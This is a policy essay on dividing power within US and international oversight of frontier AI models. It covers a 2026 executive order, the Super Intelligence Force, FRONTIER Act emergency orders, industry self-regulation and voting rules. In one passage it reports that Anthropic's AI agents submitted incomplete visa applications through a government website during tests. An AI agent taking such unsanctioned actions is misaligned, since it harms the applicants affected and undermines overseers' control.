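A careful statute would not be enough if the old powers stayed available, because an official who could not meet its evidence threshold could send another export letter instead. Congress should therefore make the new procedure the only lawful way to restrict access to a model for safety reasons, while keeping ordinary export controls for named countries and buyers. An administration could still bypass this rule, as the Bush administration did after 2001 with the 1978 law that Congress had made the exclusive route for wiretapping in foreign intelligence cases. But the rule would give a company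 a much stronger argument in court.

Companies will also try to shape the threshold. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers. Critics said its threshold for blocking a dangerous model was so high that officials would probably never use the power. The bill would also have let companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Lawmakers could avoid setting a threshold too high or too low by testing it on past cases before adopting it, including at least one model that nearly everyone agrees officials should have stopped and one that they should have left alone.

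## Dividing power within AI oversight bodies

Even a carefully worded power is easy to abuse if the official who uses it also judges the complaints about it. An overseer of frontier AI may hold up to six functions: setting standards, testing models, granting permission, investigating accidents and violations, punishing offenders, and hearing appeals. Giving them all to one body is cheaper and quicker, and lets its experts learn from every stage, but such a body rarely has a reason to expose its own mistakes.

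| Functions in the same hands | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards and testing | The body changes the pass mark to avoid an awkward result | Standards move soon after a prominent test |
| Granting permission and investigating | Investigators would have to blame their colleagues | Accident reports never criticize the approval |
| Granting permission and punishing | Companies accept weak charges to protect their next licence | Nearly every case ends in a settlement |
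| Investigating and hearing appeals | The judge has already taken a side | Almost nobody wins an appeal |
| Any of these and buying AI | The overseer uses its powers to get better terms | Enforcement follows contract disputes |

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department freely. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the board reported that helicopters and airliners had passed dangerously close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The FAA had the same data but had not acted on it.

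The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, could investigate a firm, bring the case before its own judges and then hear the appeal. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated in 2015 that the SEC had won 90 per cent of contested cases before its own judges and 69 per cent in federal court, though it may have brought its stronger cases before its own judges. In 2022 the SEC admitted that enforcement staff had been able to open memos written for the commissioners who decided cases, and it later dismissed 42 cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people facing fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury.

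### Who appoints, who overrules, who sees the evidence

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who can overrule | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The president, with Senate approval for the key official | The president | Cleared officials; developers see what officials share |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | The president | The Force and the agencies its leaders run |
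| Industry body like FINRA | Member companies and the body's own board | A public regulator, then courts | The body's staff, and the regulator on request |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless a law provides otherwise | The company, which can end the arrangement | Evaluators; outsiders see what the contract allows |
| New expert agency | The president, with Senate approval | Courts and Congress, and the president if he can dismiss its heads | The agency, the courts and congressional auditors |

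In the first two rows, one person appoints the overseers and can overrule them. Several agencies may take part, but they all answer to that person.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June, lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then use a voluntary 30-day review, and they and officials together choose which trusted partners get early access. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines.

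The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes the NSA's decision cannot appeal to an outside body. Its clause against authorizing a mandatory licence applies only to the section on frontier models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to suspend access to Anthropic's models.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, which is easier when nobody has fixed the flaws in their software. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the protective work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its protective and spying divisions in 2016. A year later, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals with a tool stolen from the NSA, which had reportedly known about the underlying Windows flaw for years.

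A model that finds hundreds of new flaws during a test would make this conflict more serious. The order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate repairs, though the NSA helps form it. A stronger safeguard would require every flaw found in testing to be reported to the software's maker within a fixed time, unless officials outside the NSA agreed to a delay.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Few other agencies can match its expertise, and secret tests are harder to train for. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen warns that too broad a definition of covered models would exhaust the few people able to evaluate them. Dividing oversight among several agencies would leave each with even fewer evaluators. One testing laboratory could serve all the agencies, provided that an investigator or a developer could commission a second test elsewhere.

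### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force had adopted its charter. It met on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to make recommendations.

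Congress gave the Force no powers over developers, and Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would punish any wrongdoing. But its leaders bring their own agencies' powers and interests to it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, which will design a system for companies to warn the government about breaches. Anthropic would report breaches through a system designed by the official who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against it. CNA also reports that David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, will lead the study of AI risks.

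The Force has already acted on one incident. Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and keep it from happening again (MeriTalk, 2026). The response was quick and probably sensible, but it means that the officials who may recommend compulsory incident reports are also handling incidents themselves, and nobody independent of them is checking whether they treat every company alike.

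The Justice Department has created its own task force, which serves as its main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force may ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges or settle an AI case. The task force also advises on legislation. Coordination can keep two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways, but it also gives officials a chance to quietly stop a case against a favoured company. Outsiders would probably not notice, because prosecutors rarely announce decisions not to bring charges. Publishing a yearly count of the cases notified, delayed and dropped would make such favouritism easier to detect.

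Kupor has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would divide the work among auditors, boards and officials, but officials who never receive the auditors' reports may not know what to verify. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would report to the company and the government at the same time.

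### Industry bodies, embedded evaluators and a new agency

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that most American brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules, examines and investigates its members, and can fine or expel them, so it holds nearly every function in the first table. The main check on FINRA is the SEC, which must approve most of its rules and can reverse its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the decision.

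An AI version of FINRA would need a public regulator with similar knowledge and powers, which the United States does not have. It would also have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. If only six companies paid for an AI body, they could agree on standards that suited them all. If a company needed membership to release a model, expelling it would amount to revoking a licence. The FINRA model could reduce a public agency's work but could not replace it.

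Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they might notice a skipped test or a worried engineer long before an annual auditor would. These embedded evaluators should be free to report what they see but should not approve models, because they would then have to defend their own approvals.

American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and may normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. But public employment doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. AI evaluators whom a developer can choose and dismiss would be under even more pressure. A law could give them a fixed term, a right to report to a regulator and protection from dismissal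 for doing so.

A new expert agency could have one office set standards, another run tests, and a third decide whether to grant permission. Accident investigators should sit outside the agency, as they do in aviation, and a court should impose serious penalties. The agency's heads would still supervise all three offices, which is the main weakness of this design. American administrative law generally bars investigators from taking part in decisions on their own cases, but it exempts agency heads.

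Congress once relied on fixed terms and members from both parties to keep agency heads independent. The Supreme Court has been letting presidents disregard such protections in more cases, and President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. An AI oversight body should therefore also have checks that do not depend on who leads it. For example, the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove, could receive the evidence behind each of the body's major decisions. It could not reverse a decision, but it could tell Congress if the evidence was missing.

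### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop or restrict work on a frontier model, including the developer's internal use of it. For example, if a licensed verifier concluded that a very large developer's new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks and that the model's safeguards did not work, the verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The timetable below starts when the Secretary serves an order.

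| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect, based on a "preliminary determination" |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy and the reasons |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | If it waited until day 10, last day for the Secretary to decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

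The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but may ignore the advice. A provisional order doesn't require a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. The final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

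The bill's standard is "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Read literally, the standard covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A Secretary could use that reading against almost any model with a dangerous ability. Congress could instead require evidence that serious harm is likely within, say, 90 days unless somebody acts.

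The hearing is the weakest check because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. The developer may see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". But no court may review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on a constitutional claim. If the Secretary lets the order lapse on day 45, a court may never examine the evidence. A company that earned $70 billion a year from the model would have lost about $8.6 billion by then, so the threat of an order alone could win concessions.

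Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must expedite the case but may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case. Breaking it can cost $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

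Section 8 would have improved the handling of Anthropic's Fable 5 in some ways. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and inform Congress within three days. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, so it would have ended without a court reviewing the evidence.

The bill would also make section 8 the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use older statutes if they gave a different reason. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence as the danger in his letter, and a future secretary could do the same unless courts were willing to examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

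The opposite failure is just as possible, because the bill requires a verifier to refer an imminent danger but doesn't require the Secretary to respond. A Secretary friendly to the company could ignore the referral. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Even without new powers, requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week, with a copy to Congress, would make inaction harder to hide.

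### Certifying states instead of companies

International bodies can also divide power by leaving most functions with their members. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organization that would certify jurisdictions. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified states and refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

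The organization would need to see how a national regulator works, but would not usually need to see a company's code or weights. It also couldn't shut a company down, so it would have much less power than a world licensing agency. But it would depend on regulators being honest, and because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a state could keep its most dangerous work in a military laboratory.

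In aviation, certification also gives power to countries with large markets. The FAA judges whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. A single country applied the international standards, and the penalty worked because Mexican airlines needed that country's market. In AI, countries with the largest markets and those that supply chips would have the same advantage, unless members had to accept the organization's ruling before restricting trade.

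Voting rules can keep one bloc from controlling an oversight body's decisions. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a 36-state council with four chambers. Major consumers of minerals, investors in seabed mining, and mineral exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and developing states elected to the other seats form the fourth chamber. Most major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. An AI body could have chambers for states with frontier developers, states that supply chips, and states with neither.

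The exact wording of the voting rule would affect who could block a decision. If the United States and China formed the first chamber alone, a rule that a majority must not *oppose* a decision would let it pass unless both objected, while a rule that a majority must *support* it would give each of them a veto. An AI body should also decide in advance whether deadlock leaves a state certified or uncertified. When the Seabed Authority's expert commission recommends a mining application, the application succeeds unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, rejects it, so deadlock favours the miner.

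A right of exit protects members from a body that turns abusive, but a state may also use it to escape inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later, it claimed it only had to wait one more day. An AI treaty should require a new notice period after any suspension and continued inspection of chips that the state obtained as a member. Under a certification system, a state that left would also lose access to chips and markets, so a small country might be unable to leave in practice.

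### Acting fast and renewing slowly

Every additional person who must agree can delay a decision. Suppose five officials each recognize 90 per cent of real dangers and mistake 10 per cent of false alarms for real dangers. If they err independently, different voting rules give the following results.

| Rule | Acts on a real danger | Acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 90% | 10% |
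| Any one of the five can act | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 99% | 0.9% |

Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all mistaken shutdowns but misses two in five real dangers. If any one official can order a shutdown, nearly every danger is caught, but many shutdowns are mistaken. A law could combine the advantages of the last three rows by letting any of the five officials suspend a model for 72 hours and requiring three of them to extend the suspension. A false alarm would then usually suspend a company's model for three days.

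These benefits disappear if the officials make the same mistakes. Five people who owe their jobs to one president, or who all rely on the same test report, may be no better than one. They should be appointed by different authorities and have access to separate technical advice.

American surveillance law already works in two stages. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize foreign intelligence surveillance without a court's approval but must apply for it within seven days. The National Emergencies Act is a worse model, because the president who benefits from an emergency also renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

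Renewal is a stronger check if it needs more support each time. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should need a simple legislative majority for the first two months, then 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Under a milder version in South Africa's constitution, an emergency lasts up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the Assembly's members.

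Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits the suspension of a single model, because the company can use the time to repair it. The rule is less suited to a long pause, since a danger may last for years while public attention fades, and a minority could then end the restrictions by blocking renewal. A law could let the full suspension lapse if a renewal vote failed but keep narrower conditions in place, such as access only for vetted users, until a simple majority voted to lift them.
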